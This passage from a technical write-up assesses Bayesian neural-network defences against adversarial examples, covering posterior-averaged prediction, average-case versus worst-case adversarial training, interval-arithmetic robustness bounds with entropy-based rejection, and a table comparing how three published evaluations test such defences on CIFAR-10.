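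One version of the defence works after training. It receives $x'$, considers which clean inputs might have produced it and averages the predictions for those inputs. The simplest form uses the $N$ training inputs as candidates:

$$p(y\mid x')\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s),\qquad w_{si}=\frac{p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)}{\sum_k p(x'\mid x_k,\theta_s)}$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$ are posterior samples. Arce and colleagues point out that this needs the whole training set at hand for every prediction. It also needs a formula for the probability of each attack, which iterative attacks such as PGD don't have.

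A test should also include inputs for which no training input is a plausible origin, because the weights in the formula still add up to 1. Suppose the assumed attack is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar input $x'$ lies at a distance of 10 from one training image and 11 from another, with everything else further away. The nearer image gets about 36,000 times the weight of the other, so the defence repeats its prediction for that image almost unchanged. If that prediction was confident, the defence accepts an input unlike any training image. The denominator of $w_{si}$ would be tiny in such a case, so a system could use this as a separate warning.

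The other version changes the training. For each training example, the network should give the right label a high probability on average over the possible attacks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\mid x,\theta}\big[p(y\mid x',\theta)\big]$$

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which the attacker always chooses the single most damaging attack and the network has one set of weights. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against kinds of attack outside it.

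Averaging can also give the strongest attack too little weight in training. The loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability of the right class, so the weights derived for the loss of the average apply. If two attacks are equally likely, and the right class keeps a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the weaker attack gets 90% of the weight in the gradient and the stronger one gets 10%. Worst-case training would use only the stronger one. The test should therefore take the worst result for each input, even though the training takes an average.

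Arce and colleagues' experiments include an attack on entropy, which goes beyond label-only testing. Such an attack can test whether someone can force refusals or get unfamiliar inputs accepted, but a test for confident errors must also change the label.

### Bounds that need no attack

For a Bayesian defence with a fixed, known set of members, one way to prove a lower bound on robustness is to find the lowest probability each member gives the right class anywhere within the radius, then average these values.

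Interval arithmetic is a simple way to bound one member. If each input to a layer with weights $W$ can move by at most $r_j$, output $i$ can move by at most

$$\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,r_j$$

Repeating this through the layers gives a range for every logit, and these ranges give a lower limit on the correct class's probability. Averaging the limits across members gives a valid bound for the defence. This bound may be pessimistic because the worst input can differ between members.

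The proof is easier when the system can reject inputs. To prove that the label can't change in a two-class problem, you have to show that the correct class keeps at least 50% of the probability. To rule out a wrong answer that the system *accepts*, a much lower probability can be enough. Suppose the system rejects inputs with more than 0.5 bits of entropy. If the correct class keeps at least 11.1%, any wrong answer has an entropy above 0.5 bits, so the system rejects it. This holds for any number of classes, because a wrong answer has the lowest entropy when one wrong class has all the remaining probability. Three members with guaranteed values of 30%, 10% and 2% for the correct class average 14%, so they rule out an accepted error even though the label might change.

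The bounds loosen quickly as the network gets deeper. In a layer with 100 inputs and weights of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ in no particular pattern, the formula multiplies the possible change by $100\times0.1=10$, while independent changes of random sign would typically combine to about $\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1$ times their size. After three such layers, the bound is about a thousand times larger than the typical change. The radius has to be very small for such a bound to prove anything. More careful methods give tighter bounds but take more computation.

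Defences that draw new weights for each prediction are harder still to certify. One approach is to bound the network's output over a box of weight values and measure how much of the posterior lies inside. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that contains 95% of the posterior must extend about 4 standard deviations either way for every weight. With a million weights, this rises only to about 5.5, but the proof has to allow for all the weights taking their worst values together. If 1,000 weights feed into a simple sum, the worst case is about 4,050 standard deviations of a single weight, whereas the sum typically varies by only about 32. A larger network therefore needs a smaller radius, or a posterior with very little spread, for the bound to be useful.

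For a small network at a small radius, a proof and an attack can together bound robust accuracy with rejection. If a proof covers 40% of inputs and the best attack leaves 70% unbroken, the true value lies between 40% and 70%. For a large image classifier at 8/255, interval bounds of this kind would normally prove nothing, so readers can judge the result only by the strength of the attack.

### The tests side by side

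The table compares the two tests with Feng and colleagues' tests of Bayesian networks, which did attack the uncertainty.

| Question | EV-AT | UCAT | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1/255 and 2/255 | 8/255 |
| Longest PGD run | 100 steps | 100 steps | 80 steps |
| AutoAttack | Yes | Yes, without its query-based attack | No |
| Attack on the uncertainty score | None described | None described | Yes, after 40 steps on the label |
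| Main measure of uncertainty | AUGRC | Calibration error and AUROC | Average selective accuracy |
| Most useful missing test | A label-and-entropy attack, scored at a threshold fixed on clean images | A push towards the likeliest wrong class, with uncertainty scored afterwards | Several step allocations at equal cost |
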